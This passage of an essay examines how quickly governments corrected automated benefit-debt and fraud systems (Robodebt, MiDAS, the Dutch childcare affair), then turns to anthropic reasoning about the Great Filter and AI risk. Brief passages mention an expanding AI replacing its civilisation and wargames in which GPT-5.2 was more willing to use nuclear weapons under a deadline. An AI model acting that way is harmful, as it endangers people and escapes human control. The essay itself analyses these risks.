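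*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, estimates that the Australian government raised 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. There is no simple error rate, but the government eventually cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

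In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. A cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015, based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the Department of Human Services paused it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman. An earlier inquiry had found that this official did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff, and that the Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that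 the scheme had changed since the advice was given.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, each of which settled only one person's case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government announced that November that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The government settled a class action in 2020.

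The software did not hinder correction. The department could pause it within weeks, and the government abandoned the method about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice. The scheme continued for five years after the first legal warning, mostly because officials withheld what they knew or believed a misleading account they had been given.

### Michigan's fraud-detection system

Michigan gave its software much more authority. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find someone guilty of fraud and begin collecting the money before anyone had looked at the case. People whom the agency had accused sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, and in that case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It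 followed "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor turned into code.

When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The rules treated claimants as having committed fraud if they failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, or if they ticked certain answers, even if they also indicated that they hadn't meant to mislead the agency. The software could not judge intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, four times as much. If a claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS arranged to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

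Staff could make these rulings too, but they applied the same logic trees. In one case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions, but the system's log recorded them as the work of an automatic process that had completed several steps within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Consultants had advised the agency to let the software recommend decisions and have examiners make them, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval to depart from a recommendation. They also advised it to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalties too harsh, although that reluctance would have protected many people.

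The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Some sources also give a figure of 93 percent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) describes the earlier review that produced it, which covered only some of the cases. In most of the cases that the final review reversed, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so neither figure measures how often the software was wrong about the money.

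Some of the other errors resemble Robodebt's. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for the cases that had involved staff. In 72 percent of the reversals among these cases, the agency had originally averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. The Australian and Michigan governments therefore made nearly the same mistake, probably because each had totals for long periods and needed figures for short ones. This lends some support to the idea that unrelated societies can make the same error with automation, though Australia and the United States have far more in common than two civilisations on different planets would.

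The agency switched off automatic fraud rulings in August 2015, after 22 months. The backlog of claimants' appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 that April, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). To settle a federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the old findings. Legislators later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

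Undoing the rule's effects took much longer than turning it off. Grant Bauserman, whose case the Michigan Supreme Court decided in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), protested on time against a demand for 19,910 dollars. The agency took his tax refund anyway, and declared its original finding void almost ten months after making it. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a 20 million dollar settlement seven years after Bauserman and others had sued. In December 2023 the agency was still planning to replace the software, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

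### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, people made more of the decisions and the injustice lasted longer. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. It stopped their childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. It also treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

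In the Dutch benefits scandal, software helped decide whom the authorities suspected, but officials and the law determined what happened next. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports testimony that "they were not automated decisions" and that somebody had made them on purpose. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report on the government's fraud policy, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), found that agencies had shared unsupported risk scores, and that flaws in how they selected people for checks made some groups more likely to be suspected. But it mainly blamed the laws, which treated small mistakes as fraud, and the people who made and applied them.

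Part of the problem was a feedback loop like the one in the imaginary tax agency. Agencies justified their spending with business cases that counted the benefit payments they would recover, which encouraged them to look for more fraud even where there was none.

The National Ombudsman had published warnings about the harsh fraud policy since 2010, but the cabinet and parliament did little about them. The administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and still failed to protect people. Members of parliament and journalists had pushed for tougher treatment of fraud, so the institutions that might have corrected the mistake had helped to cause it.

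A parliamentary committee eventually investigated, and in December 2020 it found that ministers, officials, parliament and judges had all played a part in what it called an "unparalleled wrong", according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned the following month. The 2024 inquiry concluded that the underlying patterns were still in place and that more scandals could follow. In Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), some victims said they had yet to see any effect on their own lives.

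### What made correction slow or fast

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Calculated debts | Found fraud and started collection | Helped to select suspects |
| What officials did | Designed and defended the method | Wrote the rules and ruled on some cases | Decided cases under harsh laws |
| People affected | About 433,000 | Up to 49,910 | Tens of thousands |
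| Early warning | Legal advice, November 2014 | Appeals backlog, April 2015 | Ombudsman's reports, from 2010 |
| Duration | About 4 years | 22 months | About 15 years |

MiDAS was the most automated of the three and ended soonest. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Dutch affair involved national laws that were harder to change than a program setting. Still, the cases do not support the idea that automating a decision alone makes it hard to reverse. In Australia and the Netherlands, people in authority heard the warnings and hid or ignored them.

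All three agencies helped the error continue by treating a person's failure to prove innocence as evidence of guilt. In Michigan, every unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. A manager who judged MiDAS by the amount of fraud it found would have thought it a success, and even more so as more letters went to old addresses.

Correction depended on people with information the software lacked. Welfare recipients knew when they had worked, and lawyers knew what the law required. Australia's Ombudsman was independent but had to rely on officials for the legal history, and one of them misled the investigation.

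### Whether human review catches the errors

The Michigan figures give a rough estimate of how much human review reduces errors. The share of findings that were wrong was 85 percent without an investigator and 44 percent with one. If the two groups of cases had been alike, this would mean that involving an investigator prevented about half of the wrong findings. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so some of the difference may be due to the cases themselves.

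Review by an outsider probably catches more errors than review by an examiner who follows the same logic tree as the computer and sees the same file, because that examiner has no reason to reach a different answer. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 percent of all the agency decisions that came before them, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, often because the hearing brought out facts the agency had never had.

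People can also easily overstate how much authority a government has given to AI. One test is whether the system's output takes effect when no official acts. With MiDAS it did, and the accused person lost money. If an AI system drafts a regulation that has no force until a minister signs it, the government has not delegated the decision, however advanced the system is. But if the minister signs without reading, the government has delegated the decision in practice. An announcement that a ministry is adopting AI is not enough to tell which of these arrangements it has chosen.

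### When people and AI learn from each other

Correction would be harder if the public shared the software's mistake. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how that might happen with large language models. The models learn what people believe from their text and feedback. They repeat those beliefs to users, who become more confident in them, and developers then train new models on what these users write. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population could settle permanently on a false belief this way. They use "lock-in" to mean the entrenchment of beliefs, which could happen without government involvement.

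Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, everyone takes a new measurement that contains some random error. The AI combines the people's estimates, giving each a weight λ<sub>1</sub>, and announces the result. The people combine the announcement with their own measurements, giving it a weight λ<sub>2</sub>. They treat it as independent evidence, although it is partly their own earlier opinion, and so they count the same evidence twice. The group is certain never to settle on the true value if

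(N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

With 100 people and one AI, this happens if both weights are above 0.1, that is, if each side discounts the other's stated confidence by less than a factor of ten. The expression on the left is the factor by which an old measurement's influence grows each time it travels to the AI and back. If it is above 1, the influence of the earliest measurements grows exponentially, and new measurements can never catch up because they accumulate only one at a time.

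"Never to settle on the true value" would include an answer that is wrong only in the tenth decimal place, so it is less alarming than it sounds. In this model the final answer is a weighted average of the measurements, with the most weight on the early ones. If a large group's early errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the group ends up overconfident but nearly right. The danger is greater if everyone starts with the same mistake, because the correcting evidence arrives too late to matter. People also tend to trust each source less as a group gets larger, and they can check facts elsewhere.

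Qiu and colleagues studied how beliefs might spread in ordinary language by having a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulate 100 people with opinions on a political or social question. The same model simulated an expert who read all 100 opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four questions tested. When asked whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the simulated people started out divided, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence about the world, so the result may partly reflect how one small model rewrites opinions when asked to defer to someone.

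The study's only data from real people come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. A fall in variety over time would fit the hypothesis, as would a downward turn in the trend whenever a new version of the model replaced an old one.

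Variety in these subjects fell for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence on new versions is stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data, although one of these results depended on the choice of measure. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for other differences between them, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates. Only two of those results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

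These results don't show that AI caused the loss. Something else could have changed at about the same time as a new version, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. What people type into a chatbot also doesn't reliably show what they believe. A user who used to ask about several religions and now asks only for help with essays on one may not have changed their beliefs.

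Other experiments have found that contact with AI can amplify people's biases or reduce the variety of their opinions. Qiu and colleagues point out that much of this work used artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two groups, and that most of it tested whether AI influences people but not the reverse. To keep a mistake like Robodebt from being corrected, the mechanism would also have to overcome what the victims knew first-hand. Someone who had no job in March would have to trust a chatbot a great deal to believe that they had earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight that month. A false belief about something nobody experiences directly, such as the risk of sending out a starship, would be easier to maintain.

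### From years to half a billion years

The three administrative mistakes lasted between about two and fifteen years. In the two-state model, these durations correspond to reversal rates of 0.55 to 0.07 per year. The rate assumed for human officials, 0.1, falls within this range, and the rate assumed for software that people can hardly correct, 0.001, is far below it.

The table can include only mistakes that someone has exposed, though. If there had been 200 serious errors with a reversal rate of 0.001 per year, about three would have been corrected in fifteen years, and those three would be the ones with public inquiries. The records therefore show that societies can correct automated decisions, but not what share of the errors they correct.

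The longest of these mistakes lasted about 15 years, whereas Hanson's world government would have to prevent expansion for half a billion. Records from benefits agencies can't establish what would happen over such a period, but they can show whether a mistake became impossible to reverse once the authorities wanted to reverse it, and none of these did. After its own lawyers, the courts and the public had turned against Robodebt, the Australian government would have found it at least as hard to keep the scheme going as to launch it with their full knowledge.

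All three countries had courts, elected parliaments and a press that the agencies didn't control. Automated governance would be more likely to make mistakes permanent if AI replaced those institutions too, or if they all relied on the same system for their facts. The Dutch affair, which lasted nearly four times as long as Robodebt, came closest to this, because the courts, parliament and much of the press shared the agencies' assumptions about fraud for years.

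## What the silence implies about humanity's own risk from AI

Some writers think the empty sky adds to the evidence about AI from court records and wargames on Earth. They reason that if nearly every civilisation at humanity's stage has failed, humanity should expect to fail too.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom's hope that Mars is sterile is the best-known version of this reasoning. If life began independently on two planets around one star, it has presumably begun millions of times across the Galaxy. Finding microbes would rule out only the first biological steps as candidates for the filter, but finding a vertebrate skeleton would rule out nearly all of them. Most of the filter would then lie ahead, and Bostrom sees no reason to think humanity would be luckier than the other species that reached it.

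The argument works only for life that began separately from life on Earth. Rocks sometimes travel between Mars and Earth, so microbes related to ours would show only that life had spread from one planet to the other.

It also applies only to life no more advanced than humanity. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, consider what a thorough search of other planets might find. Finding that technology is about as common as life would be evidence that the filter is behind us, while finding many planets with life but none with technology would point to a late filter. They say that even a late filter would not mean humanity was doomed, only that it had no example to follow.

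A barren Mars would not mean that humanity is safe. Bostrom points out that intelligent life might be very unlikely to arise and also very unlikely to last.

### A worked update

An invented example shows how much the silence should change someone's mind. Suppose that civilisations at humanity's stage are equally likely to be rare or common, where "rare" means that humanity would see no others whatever became of them. Suppose also that nearly all civilisations share one fate, and that nobody knows which. There is a 20 percent chance that they come to a quiet end (any extinction, stagnation or lock-in that leaves nothing visible), a 30 percent chance that an expanding AI replaces them, and a 50 percent chance that they survive and expand. Before anyone looks at the sky, the six combinations have these probabilities:

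| | Quiet end | Expanding AI | Survival and expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Civilisations are common | 10% | 15% | 25% |

If civilisations were common and either they or their AIs expanded, astronomers should have noticed. The empty sky therefore rules out the last two entries in the bottom row. The remaining four add up to 60 percent. Dividing each by that total gives a 33 percent chance of a quiet end, a 25 percent chance of an expanding AI and a 42 percent chance of survival.

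So the silence makes a quiet end more likely and an expanding AI less likely, which fits the idea that an expanding AI makes a poor filter. Whether the silence raises the total risk from AI depends on the share of quiet endings that AI would cause. In this example, that share must exceed three-eighths for the total to rise.

If *q* is the original chance of a quiet end and *r* the original chance that civilisations are rare, the chance of a quiet end after seeing an empty sky is

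*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

The silence multiplies the odds of a quiet end by 1/*r*, which is 2 here. The formula also quantifies Bostrom's fear. If someone concluded from the discovery of independent life on Mars that civilisations were 90 percent likely to be common, *r* would fall to 0.1 and the chance of a quiet end would rise to 71 percent.

The conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that all civilisations share the same fate. If their fates were independent, the silence would show only that civilisations are rare, and humanity's own chances would go back to 20, 30 and 50 percent.

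The other assumption is that astronomers would have noticed any expansion. In the grabby aliens model, they might not have, because expanding civilizations move so fast. If astronomers had an even chance of missing an expansion, the risk of a quiet end would rise only to 25 percent.

### Grace's argument from existence

Katja Grace's doomsday argument uses humanity's existence as additional evidence. It relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist.

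A thought experiment by John Leslie and Nick Bostrom illustrates the rule. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under SIA, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because it puts a hundred times as many people in your position. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds return to even, since both outcomes fill those rooms.

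In *Very Bad News*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson explains how Grace applied this to the Great Filter. The example has three equally likely worlds with three planets each. The filter stops planets before life begins in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonisation in the third. Only one planet reaches humanity's stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third. Three of the five planets humanity could be on are in the world with the late filter, so the probability that humanity is in that world rises from one-third to three-fifths.

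Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks an older argument that humanity will end soon. He now wrote that he was drastically raising his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve refuges where some people might survive a catastrophe.

In the worked example, suppose there are a hundred times as many observers like us if civilisations are common. The bottom row's 10 percent for a quiet end then gets a hundred times the weight and dominates the result.

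| What one takes into account | Quiet end | Expanding AI | Survival and expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| The silence | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| The silence and life on Mars | 71% | 11% | 18% |
| The silence and SIA | 96% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, an essay based on interviews with Carl Shulman, Xu supposes that the chance of a star producing a civilisation like humanity's is between one in ten billion and one, with every tenfold range equally likely. The silence puts the chance of a star producing an expanding civilisation at about one in ten billion. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), there is then a 90 percent chance that at least one star in ten produces a civilisation like humanity's, which would put the chance of such a civilisation going on to expand below one in a billion. Xu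 adds that the real figure can't be quite so extreme, because we would have noticed civilisations that close.

Even if life is very unlikely to begin, the Great Filter might still be ahead of us. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we probably live in a universe where life spreads from star to star, because such universes contain more observers. Life could then have begun only once and still have reached billions of planets. The paper concludes that either the filter is ahead or many aliens are hiding nearby.

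### Objections and rival rules

The main objection to SIA is that it lets people settle questions about the physical world without experiments. Bostrom's example is the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true.

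Xu quotes a similar case from Olson and Toby Ord. You hear two equally convincing lectures, one implying that civilisations can expand at no more than a tenth of the speed of light, the other that they can reach nine-tenths. Slow expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilisations like ours, so under SIA you should be 99.9 percent sure that the first lecturer was right. It seems implausible that this reasoning should settle an engineering question.

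Xu also argues that SIA doesn't lead to Grace's conclusion. A civilisation that filled a galaxy could run computer simulations of its past, containing people with experiences like ours. Xu supposes that it might create a trillion times as many such people as a galaxy of short-lived civilisations would contain. SIA would then favour the simulations by a trillion to one. Someone who accepts SIA should conclude that we live in a simulation run by a civilisation that expanded, and should have no strong view about late filters outside it. The simulations might be impossible, or the people in them might not be conscious, but a factor of a trillion is large enough to outweigh a good deal of doubt. The objection works against anyone who trusts SIA, because the same reasoning produces both conclusions, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe that we live in a simulation.

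The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of a "reference class" of observers. In the coin example, SSA gives heads and tails even odds when you wake up. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads, compared with one person in a hundred after tails.

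The results for the Great Filter depend on who belongs to the class of observers, and there is no agreed way to choose it. If the class contains only people at humanity's stage, the probabilities stay at 33, 25 and 42 percent. Suppose instead that it also includes later generations, and that an expanding civilisation has a thousand later people for every early one. Being early would then be very unlikely in any future where humanity expands, so the chance of survival falls below 0.1 percent and the chance of a quiet end rises to 57 percent. If AIs are as numerous and also count as observers, the chance of a quiet end rises to 99.8 percent.

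In the thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compared SIA and SSA with a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, which weighs each possible world by the chance that it contains someone with exactly your memories and experiences. Grace held that at most one of the three can be correct, but found that they generally imply a greater risk of extinction than people otherwise think, although SSA does not for some choices of its parameters. This agreement makes the warning harder to dismiss, but all three rules could be wrong. Xu objects that full non-indexical conditioning works like SIA only where no two observers have identical experiences, yet the rule predicts many observers with duplicate experiences.

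Philosophers have not settled the matter. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, examined several arguments for SIA and found them flawed or inconclusive. But *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues, in effect, that every other view leads to the older doomsday argument and to even stranger conclusions. Xu and Shulman prefer something close to Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, in which you look for the choice that would be best for everyone in your position to make, without first needing a probability that you are any one of them.

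### An empty Galaxy without a late filter

Perhaps the silence needs no special explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, an Oxford working paper, that the puzzle comes from treating guesses as certainties.

Their simplest example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star produces a civilisation. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars has 100 civilisations on average. The probability that it has none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the galaxy is empty in 21 percent of simulations, because a few low factors can make the product tiny.

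Sandberg and colleagues then did the same for the Drake equation, first drawing each term at random from published estimates and then using ranges they themselves considered reasonable. They treated an average of less than one civilisation per galaxy as meaning we are alone in ours.

| | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Terms drawn from published estimates | 30% | 10% |
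| The three researchers' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, after allowing for the silence | 53% to 99.6% | 39% to 85% |

The last row depends on which observations one uses. Radio searches of nearby stars change the figures by a few points at most, but the absence of any settlement in our part of the Galaxy changes them enormously.

Most of the uncertainty concerns how often life begins. Nobody knows how the first molecules came to copy themselves, and Sandberg and colleagues let the rate vary over about 200 powers of ten. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other term in the Drake equation, this range gives a 41 percent chance that humanity is alone in the Galaxy.

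When they take the silence into account, their median estimate of how often life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by at most a factor of about two. They conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare and gives no good reason for pessimism about humanity's survival. With their 52 percent as the value of *r*, the worked example gives a 32 percent chance of a quiet end, which is higher than 20 percent but far too low for a Great Filter.

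The result about lifetimes comes partly from how the model is set up. Sandberg and colleagues account for the absence of settlers using the rate at which civilisations arise, and the lifetime term, L, cancels out of that calculation. A disaster that stops civilisations from spreading would have to appear in another term, the share that become detectable, which they allow to vary only between 0.01 and 1. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if that term were much more uncertain, or if the uncertainty about past steps were reduced to less than seven powers of ten.

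Critics have disputed the 200 powers of ten. One reran the model assuming that life begins on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, with slightly more optimistic values for other parameters, and got a 6 percent chance that the Galaxy is otherwise empty. Using that figure as *r* in the worked example would give an 81 percent chance of a quiet end. The critic relied partly on how early life appeared on Earth. Sandberg and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since observers can only arise where life started early enough to produce them.

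The same critic noticed that the method is lopsided. The share of planets with life can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so extra uncertainty nearly always makes humanity look more alone. Discovering a possible new route to life could widen the range and perversely lower the estimate. This is a fair objection to the exact percentages, but nobody has yet shown that life can't be extremely unlikely to begin, which is what it would take to bring the paradox back.

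Sandberg and colleagues' answer doesn't work for people who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA). As Xu points out, SIA gives them overwhelming reason to reject a very strong early filter, however uncertain the biology is.

### Whether the silence should change AI policy

Policymakers can learn little about AI from the silence, because it raises the odds of every catastrophe that would leave a civilization silent by the same factor. Someone who thought an engineered plague twice as likely as an automated war before considering the silence should still think so afterwards. The silence therefore gives a government no reason to move money from pandemic prevention to AI safety.

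Evidence from AI systems themselves is more specific than the silence. In Payne's wargames, GPT-5.2 was much more willing to use nuclear weapons when the game had a deadline. A defence ministry could respond by testing its systems under deadlines, and could repeat the experiment with each new model. It could not learn what to test from the silence. Anyone whose estimate of AI risk already accounts for the silence would also be counting it twice if they raised the estimate again because of it.

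For people who accept SIA, the change is larger and stranger. In the worked example, SIA cuts the risk from an expanding AI from 30 percent to 1.4 percent, which would be a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence and build shelters instead. Few governments would want to close an AI safety institute because of a disputed rule about counting observers. They would also have a practical reason to hesitate, because if a late filter stops virtually everyone, most precautions will fail, including shelters. A precaution that works only if there is no such filter can still be the best one available, even to someone who gives that possibility a 4 percent chance.

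A very strong late filter would be an awkward premise for a campaign to regulate AI. Many of the lost civilisations would presumably have seen the danger and tried to regulate it. If virtually all of them failed anyway, the usual kind of regulation doesn't work, and humanity would need to find something they didn't try.

Garrett's call for regulation doesn't depend on the astronomy. His worries about war, loss of control and slow-moving law all concern AI on Earth, and even his limit of 100 to 200 years is based only on dates from Earth.

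If biologists proved that life begins only once in a trillion galaxies, the silence would no longer be a puzzle, but AI would be exactly as dangerous as before. Toby Ord co-wrote the paper that finds no grounds for pessimism in the silence, yet according to Wilman and colleagues, he puts the chance that humanity will be destroyed within the next century at one in six.
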